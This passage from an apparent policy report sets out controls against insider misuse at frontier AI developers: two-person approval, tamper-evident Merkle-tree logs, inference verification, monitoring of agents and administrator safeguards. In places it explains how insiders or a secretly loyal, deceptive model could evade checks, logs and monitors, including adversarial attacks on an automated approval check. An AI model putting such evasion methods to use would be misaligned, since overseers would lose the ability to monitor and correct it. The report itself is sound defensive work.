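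Anthropic argued in a 2023 post that producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software, so the same standards should largely apply. They do apply to prompts, filters and routing rules, which are text that a colleague can read, but they are harder to apply to weights. A signed record can show that the deployed weights came from a particular training run, with approved code and data, but no reviewer can read the weights themselves to see what the model learned. SLSA calls for human-understandable presentations of changes that are not plain text. For weights, the nearest equivalent is probably a set of test results from before and after the change, but someone who had planted a hidden loyalty in the model would make sure those results looked normal.

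Google says that some work does not suit human review before deployment, such as the iterative development of machine learning code. It uses alternative controls for this work but does not describe them. This is another gap in Google's account, and it matters more at a frontier AI developer than at most companies, because a frontier developer does a great deal of this work and its researchers may change their code many times a day. Such a company could let researchers experiment within a budget and require the full process only when a model or piece of code moves from research to production.

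Companies that adopt such a system late can expect problems at first. Lees and Chuvakin say that Google first ran its policies in a mode that only reported violations, and that its operations staff fixed problems instead of preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually blocks violations almost from the start.

### Who should approve?

These rules assume that the approver refuses bad requests. Suppose that 50 colleagues are qualified to approve, and each has an independent 5% chance of approving a bad request. If the requester can keep asking until somebody agrees, she fails only if all 50 refuse. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so she succeeds about 92% of the time. Asking just 14 colleagues gives her a better than even chance. If the system instead picks one approver at random and a refusal is final, she succeeds 5% of the time.

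| How the system handles a bad request | Working | Chance it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Requester may try all 50 | 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ | 92% |
| Requester may try all 50 but needs two approvals | 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ | 72% |
| Requester may try all 50, but one refuser in five reports her, which ends the attempt | 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) | 21% |
| System picks one approver at random | 0.05 | 5% |
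| System picks two at random and needs both | 0.05² | 0.25% |

*All probabilities are illustrative.*

A second signature adds little protection if the requester can choose both signers. Showing every earlier refusal to the next person asked, or sending each one to the security team, helps more because the requester can no longer ignore a refusal and quietly ask someone else.

Real colleagues' judgments are not independent. They may share a blind spot because they all learned from the same checklist or trust the same test results. In the extreme case, everyone would approve the same one bad request in 20 and reject the rest, so the requester succeeds 5% of the time whether she or the system chooses the approver. Colleagues may also differ in ways that she knows about. If five of them approve half of all bad requests and the other 45 approve none, a randomly chosen approver still approves 5%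 on average. But if she can choose, she will ask the careless five in turn, and the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The second case seems more realistic, since people in an office generally know who reads things properly.

A randomly assigned approver may not understand the job. Barrett and colleagues observe, in discussing audits, that teammates can spot even well-disguised misuse because they know what the work normally requires. A company could therefore require one approval from a teammate and another from a random member of a qualified pool outside the team. If an insider can choose which teammate to ask, adding the teammate's approval barely lowers the insider's chance of success, from 5% to 4.6% (0.92 × 0.05), but the teammate would catch honest mistakes that an outsider might miss.

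Pressure from a superior is harder to deal with. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who feels unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over their desk. Suppose that a requester manages ten of the 50 approvers, and that each of the ten would pass a bad request from her 60% of the time, while the other 40 would each pass it 5% of the time. Random assignment would then let through (10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.05) ÷ 50, or 16%, of her bad requests. Excluding her subordinates from the draw brings this back to 5%. If the requester is the chief executive, all 50 approvers are her subordinates, and any of them might pass a bad request 60% of the time.

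Barrett and colleagues warn that an approval system is of little value unless people can say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all approvals. Both measures would help an employee reviewing a senior engineer's request. They would help much less against a chief executive to whom the investigators also report, and Forethought wants security measures to hold against even the most senior insiders. SLSA is not designed to do this. It can reduce the risk from insiders at a trustworthy organisation, but it does not address an organisation that sets out to produce malicious software. For a handful of actions, such as changing the list of approvers, a company could require a signature from someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

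### Delay, habit and too much code

The usual objection to approval rules is that they cause delays. A researcher whose job waits overnight for approval loses a day, and competition between companies will put pressure on managers to loosen the rule. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity, though it thought companies could limit the effect.

Approval by habit may be a worse problem, because the delay remains but the protection is lost. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. It also describes a controlled study in which a vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a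 session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were supervising a program, not applying a two-person rule, and nothing of theirs was at risk. An engineer who signs a colleague's request under her own name, on a permanent record, might take more care. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session fits South's warning that overloaded approvers start to agree by reflex. More encouragingly, when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those users may have just wanted a different plan, but people seem to think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones.

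AI-written code greatly increases the volume of changes that need review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that code output per engineer at the company had grown by 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that reviewers there and at its customers skimmed many changes instead of reading them closely. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports a larger increase, with engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude, the company's model, writes about 80% of the code merged, and an internal agent merges more than half of it. By September 2026 Claude's share had passed 90%, according to an Anthropic securities filing.

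Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that projects of some size accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer on GitHub, where the code was hosted, for 44% of them. The sample is small, and a person may have read some of those changes before submitting them. Even so, teams are unlikely to keep following a rule that requires a person to read every line closely when agents write this much code.

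The best reply is to apply the rule to only a few actions. Suppose that engineers at the example company of 3,000 merge 2,000 changes a day, and that a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change would take 1,000 hours a day, the full working time of 125 people. If only 40 of those changes affect system prompts, safety filters, routing rules or production weights, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction. In a conversation published by Willison (2026), members of the team behind its coding agent said that another agent now merges 65% of their product changes, while people still review the critical ones.

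If only critical changes need a second reviewer, the rule's protection depends on how the company decides which changes are critical. SLSA gives the example of a team that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which it identifies by file type. An attacker in this example avoids review by disguising a program as a help file. A company should therefore classify changes by what the running program could affect. Google's policies do something similar. They apply to the identity under which a job runs, so the same code may be subject to different requirements in different places.

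Companies can also automate the first review of a code change. Anthropic runs AI agents over nearly every change, and the share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. These figures measure review activity more than safety, and none come from changes that a colleague wrote to deceive reviewers, but they suggest that a human approver would have more information. Experiments in other workplaces provide evidence on whether a second signature reduces errors and fraud.

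### Can an AI be the second person?

A company might reasonably want to let an AI give the approval, based on the results of Anthropic's study. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It stopped 800 that a human had approved, while humans stopped only six that it had allowed. Its performance did not decline over a long session, and unlike an employee, it has no manager who could pressure it.

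But those commands were clearly dangerous, and an insider would disguise hers. Apollo Research attacked the same check with examples designed to get past it, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. An employee who can run the check privately can also keep trying. If her attempts were independent, ten different versions of a request would give her a 52% chance of getting at least one past a check that misses 7%, and no colleague would notice the failed attempts. She might even be able to edit the checking model's instructions or retrain it. The risk is greater in Forethought's scenario of a model with a secret loyalty, because the model approving requests could itself be part of the conspiracy.

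A two-person rule also works partly because the second person has to accept responsibility for the approval and could refuse or tell somebody else. Another copy of a model adds nobody who could be disciplined for a bad approval or who might go to the board. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human for two-person review, although an organisation may exempt some automated tools, such as programs that copy code between repositories. Its threat guidance notes that an attacker could take over such a tool, and recommends requiring two people, not counting the tool. Anthropic does not let its review agents approve changes, and says that decision belongs to a human.

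If an agent writes a change and the engineer who instructed it gives the only approval, only one person is involved, however many agents comment on it. Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers set the direction and own the final approval, which could mean one person or two. Under SLSA, one trusted person can submit a change and another can review it, but if the agent submits it under its own identity, two people must review it.

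An AI can still help review requests if it can reject them but not approve them. A company could let it block a request or send it to the security team, and count only human approvals. Wrongly blocking a request might then delay someone's work by an afternoon, but a second person would still review any bad request the AI missed. The company should log every refusal so that it can see when an employee repeatedly submits new versions of a blocked request.

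## Keeping usage logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

The gateway and the approval system both produce records, and an insider who has misused a model has a reason to change them. Cryptography can expose such a change to anyone who kept one short string from an earlier version of the log. It cannot ensure that records are true when they are written, so the log's reliability also depends heavily on what is recorded and which machine records it.

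### What a record should hold

A record has to answer the questions that an investigator would ask months later, when the people involved may have left.

| | Staff query | Compute job |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The employee, any agent acting for her, and the device | The submitter, and everyone who approved or refused the job |
| Which model | A hash of the weights, plus the system prompt, tools and sampling settings | Hashes of the starting weights, code, settings and dataset |
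| When | The times when the query arrived and the answer left | The start and end times, and the machines used |
| Why | The stated purpose and the project number | The same, with the approved budget in chip-hours |
| Permission | The access token and the approval behind it | The signed approval |
| Result | The prompt and the output, or hashes of them | The chip-hours used, a hash of every checkpoint, and where each copy went |

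The record identifies the model by a hash of its weights because somebody could load altered weights under the old name. The sampling settings include the seed, a number from which the server generates the random choices in an answer, so that the company can rerun the same query later.

A company can log the full text of prompts and outputs or only their hashes. Full text takes little storage, since 20 million sessions a month at 50 kilobytes each come to one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. But a log of everything a helpful-only model has written about nerve agents is itself dangerous. A hash alone, however, is limited evidence. It can confirm that a transcript is genuine if somebody produces one, but nobody can recover the text from it.

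One compromise is to encrypt the text, keep it in a separate store that few people can open, and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete old transcripts and still check the log. Anyone with the hash of a short prompt might be able to work out the prompt by hashing likely guesses. The gateway can prevent this by adding a long random string to each prompt before hashing it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (LessWrong, April 2025) that companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on worrying patterns. He was mainly worried about the models themselves. Companies were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests, and a deceptive model might exploit that work to escape. He thought companies would probably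 soon also need systems that could intervene while a model was working.

Adler concluded from public materials that most internal use went unmonitored, and advised readers to assume so unless a company said otherwise. A company's silence is weak evidence of what it does, and the post is now over a year and a half old. But the argument for logging all use also applies to staff, because an insider who knows that some routes to a model are unlogged will use those.

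### Hash functions and hash chains

The hashes in these records come from a hash function, written H, whose output has the same length however long the input is. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one comma in a long transcript produces a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. The best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or over ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

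A hash chain uses this property to protect a whole log. Writing ‖ for joining two strings end to end, and starting from a fixed value h₀, the logging system computes for each new entry

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ).

Each hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point and on their order. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and a researcher rewrites entry 400 to hide what she asked a helpful-only model. This changes h₄₀₀, which changes h₄₀₁, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀. Anyone who wrote down the old h₁₀₀₀ can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect.

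If the researcher controls the log server, she can recompute the last 601 hashes in a fraction of a second. The altered chain is then consistent, and others can detect the change only by comparing the new h₁₀₀₀ with a copy of the old one that she cannot alter.

Chains are also slow to check. To prove that a particular entry is in the log, the company has to send a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. They proposed a tree instead, and their prototype's proof took about 3 kilobytes.

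### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. With four entries, the calculation is:

```
L1 = H(0 ‖ entry1)     L2 = H(0 ‖ entry2)
L3 = H(0 ‖ entry3)     L4 = H(0 ‖ entry4)
P  = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)    Q  = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
R  = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)      (the root)
```

The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a log entry. This version comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) specify its second version, which has experimental status, and note that the tree is essentially Crosby and Wallach's.

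An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the company gives an auditor the entry, L4 and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root she already holds. She does not need to see entries 1, 2 and 4. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, has 20 levels above the entries, and the proof needs one 32-byte hash for each level, or 640 bytes in total. If the log doubles, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

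A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose a log of four entries with root R gains three more, and the hash covering entries 5 to 7 is S. The new root is R′ = H(1 ‖ R ‖ S). An auditor who kept R needs only S to check this. If someone has altered any of the first four entries, the left half of the tree no longer hashes to R, and nobody can find an S that makes the equation work. Other log sizes can need longer proofs. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes, for example. The maximum for a log of n entries is log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For 2²⁰ entries that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

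Trees can also prove that a search result is complete, which would be useful when an auditor should see only some sessions. In a scheme that Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation, the logging system marks certain entries, and each point in the tree carries the mark if anything beneath it does. The hashes cover the marks, so removing a mark later would change the root. A developer could mark every helpful-only session. When an auditor asks for those sessions, the developer sends the marked entries and a hash for each branch it leaves out, and the auditor checks that none of the omitted branches carries a mark. The same method works with numbers. If each point carries the largest chip-hour figure beneath it, an auditor can request all jobs above 10,000 chip-hours and check that the list includes every such job in the log.

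Tamper-evident logging is fast enough to be practical. The 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. Twenty million sessions a month is about eight a second, so a hundred records per session would produce about 800 entries a second, which the prototype could have handled.

### Why an outsider should hold the root

All these proofs compare the log with a root that the auditor already trusts. If she gets the root from the company on the day of the audit, the company can rewrite the log that morning, build a new tree and give her the new root, and every proof will pass. If the head of security holds the old root, an ordinary engineer cannot replace it, but the chief executive can order the head of security to do so.

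Crosby and Wallach designed their system to treat the organisation running the log as completely untrusted, and they assume only that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Whoever adds an entry receives a signed root and must pass it to the auditors immediately. This stops that party from later agreeing with the organisation to rewrite the entry.

A frontier developer could send its latest root every hour to an accounting firm, a regulator or a competitor. At 32 bytes each, a year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes, and the roots reveal nothing about any prompt. The interval matters because an insider who controls the log server can change a new entry unnoticed until the next root is sent. The recipient will also notice if the roots stop coming, for instance because someone has switched off the logging.

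Holding roots protects the log only if somebody checks them. A log operator who knows that nobody will check a root can tamper unnoticed with the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to check every root or entry, but each root needs some chance of being checked, and the operator must not be able to predict which ones auditors will choose.

### Different logs for different auditors

A company could also keep two logs, showing the board's auditor one that omits the chief executive's queries and a regulator the full version. Both logs have valid trees, so the auditor and the regulator can each run inclusion and consistency proofs for years without finding anything wrong.

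The auditors can detect whether the company has shown them different logs by comparing the roots they hold. If their roots differ for the same number of entries, the logs are different, and the company's signature on both roots proves it to anyone else. If one root covers a million entries and the other covers 1,000,500, the auditors can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the company cannot produce if the first million entries differ.

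Certificate Transparency does not fully solve this problem. Laurie and colleagues say that a log can defeat the auditing they describe by showing different clients different views, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors and the people who add entries share roots with each other, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Publication seems simpler for an AI company, which would have only a few auditors, and a root printed in a newspaper is difficult to withdraw.

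### Queries that never reach the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees can prove that nobody has changed an entry since it was logged, but not that every query was logged or that the entries were true. If an employee runs a model on an unmonitored machine, the log stays consistent but has no record of what she did. Crosby and Wallach accept that someone could insert false entries, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an entry unnoticed once it has been correctly logged.

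An employee can edit a logging tool that runs on her laptop. Logging is harder to evade if the gateway writes the record before passing on the query, because she would then have to compromise the gateway or go around it.

Certificate Transparency suggests a way to make the logging system harder to bypass. A certificate log returns a signed receipt for each submission, and the long-term plan is for browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which would force issuers to log them. Similarly, a developer could set its model servers to refuse any query without a receipt from the logging system. If the company later could not show the matching log entry, the receipt would be evidence that the query had been submitted for logging. Requiring receipts would not stop someone who loads the weights on her own server.

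Website owners also watch certificate logs for certificates they never requested. A developer could similarly send each employee a monthly summary of the sessions under her name, so she could notice any she did not run. That might reveal a borrowed password or a shared key, but it wouldn't reveal her own misuse.

A company can check the log independently by comparing it with how long its chips were in use. Suppose 1,000 chips serve its internal models, which gives it 24,000 chip-hours a day. On Tuesday, the logged queries account for an estimated 20,000 chip-hours and the chips were idle for 3,400, which leaves 600 unexplained. The estimate is inexact because the time a query takes depends on its length and on what else is running. If it is accurate to within 3%, it could be off by as much as 600 chip-hours, enough to explain the whole gap. At 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second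 per chip, 600 chip-hours is about 2.2 billion tokens, far more than a lone employee needs to ask for help with a weapon.

*These figures are illustrative.*

The comparison works better for large jobs. An unlogged job that used 10,000 chip-hours in one day would stand out, but the same job spread over a month would use only about 333 chip-hours a day and might not. The check therefore suits Forethought's scenario, in which a few leaders secretly direct a huge number of copies of a model, better than it suits the misuse of a single chat session. It is also more sensitive for individual machines, because activity on a machine that should have been idle can be spotted without an estimate. The usage figures should come from people who do not run the gateway, such as the data centre's operators or a cloud provider that bills by the hour.

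### Signing outputs and running them again

A company can also have its model servers use a private key to sign each answer together with its prompt and a hash of the model's weights. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the private key. If the company's other systems reject unsigned text, output from an unlogged model cannot enter a training dataset or a code repository. A person can still read an unsigned answer on a screen, so signing does more to prevent sabotage than to stop an employee from getting dangerous instructions.

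A signature shows which key signed an answer, but not that the model named in the record wrote it. Someone who controls the server could run altered weights and sign the results as usual. To check for this, the company can run the prompt again on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. But even an unaltered model can answer the same prompt differently, because chips round numbers as they add them and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

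Their method uses the seed from the log. At each step, the model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The server adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The seed fixes the noise, so a verifier with the same seed and weights should almost always choose the same token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where the tokens differ, the verifier subtracts the total for the logged token from the total for the token it would have chosen. Rounding is a good explanation for a difference of 0.01 (7.31 minus 7.30), but a difference of 3.21 (7.31 minus 4.10) probably has another cause. A single token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the differences over many tokens.

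With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect when a server had substituted a version of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits each. Small changes were harder to detect. On one of the models, a slightly raised temperature was difficult to distinguish from normal variation when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip. A model with its refusals removed would probably match the original on ordinary prompts and differ sharply on prompts the original refuses, so the verifier would need to check sessions that contain such prompts.

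Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. Cryptographers can prove that a model ran correctly without anyone rerunning it, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a larger system, in which a server logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated machine reruns a random sample. The system is meant to catch someone who controls a model server and smuggles the weights out in ordinary-looking answers. The same check could also expose a log entry that names the wrong model. If an employee used a helpful-only model but logged the session under the released one, rerunning the prompt on the released model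 would be unlikely to reproduce the answer.

The system depends on a trustworthy log, so it cannot replace one. Rinberg and colleagues assume that logging is complete and correct, and describe two ways an attacker could defeat the check if it is not. The attacker could leave an answer out of the log, or could send one answer while logging what the model would really have said, which would pass when the verifier recomputes it. To protect existing records, they suggest one Merkle tree for queries and answers and another for model checkpoints. Other systems would keep the hashes they encounter and periodically check that those hashes are still in the trees, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once.

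Random sampling also works much better against frequent cheating than against a single lie. If 1% of records are false, rerunning about 460 of them gives a 99% chance of including at least one false record. If only two records in 20 million are false, the company has to rerun 90% of all the records for the same chance, because 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99.

Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, has begun to put similar ideas into practice. In early 2026 it set a goal, archived in its *Previous goals*, of signing model outputs so that they could be traced to a specific set of weights. It was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training to sabotage its work or use the models for their own ends. In the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to test whether answers from its live systems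 came from the intended weights. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one integrity glitch, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

Catching a real fault suggests that the signing works on live traffic, which a laboratory test could not show. But the fault was accidental, and an insider would try to avoid detection. The update also leaves out what share of outputs the prototype checks. Nor does it identify who holds the signing keys, although an engineer who can copy a key can sign anything. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference", because it believes there are several ways to gain high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

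### Finding two sessions in 20 million

Even a complete and accurate log is of little use if nobody can find the misuse in it. Suppose staff and their agents run 20 million sessions a month, two of which are misuse, and a monitoring program wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate sessions. The program would still raise about 20,000 false alerts a month, so even if it caught both cases of misuse, only about one alert in 10,000 would be genuine.

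GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) describes how frontier companies look for misbehaving agents. A separate AI model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity, and people then review the alerts. At ten minutes each, 20,000 alerts a month would take about 3,300 hours, or full-time work for 21 people. Each reviewer would see a genuine case about once every ten months. People quickly start to approve requests by reflex, so some reviewers would probably dismiss a genuine case.

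| What the company screens | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 million sessions, 0.1% false alarms | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, with a second check that clears 99% of false alerts | 200 | 1 in 100 |
| All sessions, one false alarm in 10 million | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 4,800 helpful-only sessions, 10% false alarms | 480 | 1 in 240 |

*All figures are illustrative, and assume that the screening catches both real cases. In the last row, both cases are among the helpful-only sessions.*

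The second check looks like the easiest improvement, but the table overstates its benefit. If one model flags an innocent session, another will often flag it too, so the second check would probably clear fewer than 99% of the false alerts. It might also clear a real case.

Screening only the helpful-only sessions is more promising, and the access limits described earlier make it possible. In the example company of 3,000, staff have 240 person-days of helpful-only access a month, or 4,800 sessions at 20 a day. The false alarm rate would be much higher (the table assumes 10%) because these employees ask about topics like nerve agents as part of their job. One person could review the resulting 480 alerts in about two weeks. The company would miss any misuse of its ordinary models, so it would need a less laborious check for those.

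The other fields in the record can help reviewers distinguish legitimate testing from misuse. A question about nerve agents is unremarkable from a chemistry evaluator, but more suspicious if her project is about cybersecurity, or if she requested eight hours of access and never ran the test she described. Adding up alerts by person may also help. Twenty thousand alerts among 3,000 employees is an average of fewer than seven each, so a product designer with 40 deserves a closer look.

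Anthropic plans to have AI do much of this work. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and models. An insider who can privately test her requests against such a monitor may learn to get past it. But she cannot test them against monitors that don't exist yet, so a company that keeps its logs can screen old sessions again whenever it has a better monitor. Deleting the logs after 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's survey question, would give up most of that advantage. The search is also far easier once a colleague's report or an outside investigation has named someone, because the company then has to search about 6,700 sessions a month, the average for one employee in this example, instead of 20 million.

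## Administrators, emergency access and who audits the auditors

Gateways, approval systems and logs are software that somebody has to maintain. A privileged administrator is someone who can change the access rules, the logging system or the machines they run on, and who can therefore undo every control described so far, sometimes with a single command. A company has to decide who oversees its administrators and who oversees the people in that role.

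### The chain above an ordinary user

Suppose the researcher at the example company of 3,000 still wants the helpful-only model after her eight-hour grant expires. The gateway blocks her request, but several other people could get the model for her, or for themselves, if nothing restricted them.

| Who | What this person could do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Ask the gateway for another grant |
| Cluster administrator | Log in to the machines that hold the weights, run the model there and switch off the logging program |
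| Identity administrator | Give anyone the evaluator's role, or reset a colleague's login and act under that name |
| Cloud provider's staff | Reach the rented machines, or the software that runs beneath the developer's own |
| Chief executive | Order any employee above to act, and dismiss whoever refuses |

Barrett and colleagues rate access to infrastructure as high risk, even when the data on it is open to the whole company, because anyone with that access can reduce logging or change the encryption requirements.

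The identity administrator is easy to overlook, but every other control depends on the identity system to establish who is making a request. Someone who can create accounts can create two and use one to approve the other's requests. The log would then show two employees following the two-person rule, and its hash tree would still be valid.

A chief executive who lacks the skills or credentials to do any of this can order an administrator to do it, and can fire one who refuses. The replacement will know why the previous administrator was fired and may be more likely to comply.

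### Fewer administrators, and two people for every rule change

Almost nobody at Google holds administrator rights permanently. According to Google's description of its production controls, last updated in June 2024, engineers who are eligible for a powerful role receive it only on request, much as in Anthropic's 2023 proposal, and typically hold it for less than a day.

Even then, most of them work through safe proxies, which are programs that run approved commands on an engineer's behalf. In an example Google published, an engineer wants to stop a job. The proxy records her command, checks that she belongs to the administrators' group, waits for a lead administrator to approve, and only then runs it. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Google estimates that the wider programme, which aims to keep staff from working directly on production systems, could have prevented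 or lessened about 13% of the outages it evaluated, though this is evidence more about mistakes than about malice.

The proxy is also a target, since so many commands pass through it. Google limits the damage by running each request under the authority of the person who made it, so the proxy has no high privileges of its own. The policy file, which sets out who may run which commands, is a weaker point. Google admits that the file can contain errors, and an insider could add one on purpose. A two-person rule therefore has to cover the policy file, the list of lead administrators and the creation of accounts. If it leaves one out, an administrator can use that gap to get around the rest.

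Reducing the number of administrators, as the US National Security Agency set out to do after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, also creates risks. A company that goes from 40 administrators to four has 36 fewer people who could abuse their access. But each of the remaining four then has only three possible approvers, all of them close colleagues, and a chief executive who wants to misuse the system has fewer people to persuade. Administrator access is also hard to remove for some work. A few Google teams still type commands directly on machines to debug low-level faults, though they need another person's authorisation first.

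### Who reviews the administrators' work

One team should run the systems and another should check the records, so that nobody audits their own work. When Google's engineers need a command that nobody anticipated, they send it through a proxy run by a security team, so the engineers do not control the record of what they did.

Teammates are the reviewers who best understand the work, but Barrett and colleagues point out that a teammate may be a friend of the person under review, and that an outside firm may want the company to hire it again. Google has teams review their own emergency access and has a central group look for attackers who move between teams. The central group can also add tripwires, which are extra logged events that few people know about, so an administrator who had carefully disabled the ordinary logging might still set one off.

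The reviewers also need to be monitored, because someone who can open every transcript could misuse the dangerous ones or warn a friend that an investigation has begun. The company can log what reviewers read and have the operations team keep that log, so each team checks the other. However, one executive often manages both teams, which is another reason to have an outsider hold the log's root hashes.

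### Splitting a key among five people

Some powers are too dangerous for one administrator to hold, such as the key that signs changes to the access rules. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Take five holders, of whom three must act. A real key is an enormous number, but let this one be 7, and let all arithmetic be modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The company chooses a random curve whose value at x = 0 is the key:

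f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

Each holder receives one point on it.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, f(x) | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can work back to x = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula is

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7.

Holders 1 and 2 cannot do this. For each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one such curve passes through their two points, so they cannot rule out any key from their shares.

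If each holder has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to a bad request, the chance that at least three agree is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder. The arrangement also tolerates absences. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, three or more are available 99% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 59%.

*All probabilities are illustrative.*

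Rebuilding the key puts it on one machine, and whoever runs that machine can copy it. In newer schemes, each holder produces part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. The holders still have to understand what they are signing.

Splitting a key gives no protection from a chief executive who can instruct three of the five holders. If two holders are employees and three are outsiders, the chief executive needs at least one outsider to sign, but the three outsiders could change the company's rules without its agreement. A four-signature rule would stop the outsiders from acting alone and require the chief executive to get two of them to sign, but on the same assumptions the company would be unable to act about 8% of the time.

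### Checks in hardware and copies elsewhere

An administrator who controls a machine can replace its logging program, so a company may want the hardware to check the software. Google puts its own security chip, Titan, in its servers, and the machines verify their software at each step of starting up. A frontier developer could go further by encrypting its weights and releasing the decryption key only to a machine whose chip confirms that the machine is running approved software, including the logging program. If an administrator removed the logging program, the machine could not load the model.

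Somebody still has to approve the list of permitted software, which changes with every update. That person becomes the new privileged administrator, so signing the list is a good use for the split key. The chip's manufacturer also has to be trustworthy.

The other safeguard is to copy each record to an outside holder as soon as the gateway writes it. Unlike the hourly roots described earlier, a full copy preserves what the log contained before someone altered it. The company can encrypt the copy so that the holder cannot read it. The safeguard is weaker if the company can cancel the arrangement at will, because it can then choose when the copying stops.

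### Break-glass access, step by step

Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses normal approval, named after the fire alarms that people reach by breaking glass. A company needs it because approval systems fail, and a faulty update can lock out everyone, including the people who would repair the system.

Suppose that at three on a Sunday morning the policy program starts refusing every request, and the safety filter on the live model has stopped working. Emergency access could proceed like this:

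1. **Trigger.** The on-call engineer declares an emergency and cites the incident that the monitoring system has opened. She logs in with a credential that only a few people hold.
2. **Alarm.** The system alerts the security team and someone outside her reporting line before it lets her in, so she cannot suppress the message.
3. **Expiry.** Her access ends after an hour. She can renew it only if a second person agrees.
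4. **Recording.** A machine that she does not administer records every command and its result, and sends a copy elsewhere.
5. **Review.** By Wednesday, a teammate and a security reviewer compare the recording with the incident. If they miss the deadline, the system suspends her emergency rights and tells the head of security.

*The times are illustrative.*

Barrett and colleagues would generally give emergency access for failures of the access system itself only to the team that keeps the service running, and would let it work only from particular rooms with extra physical locks. They also want the team to test the mechanism regularly so that it finds any faults before an emergency.

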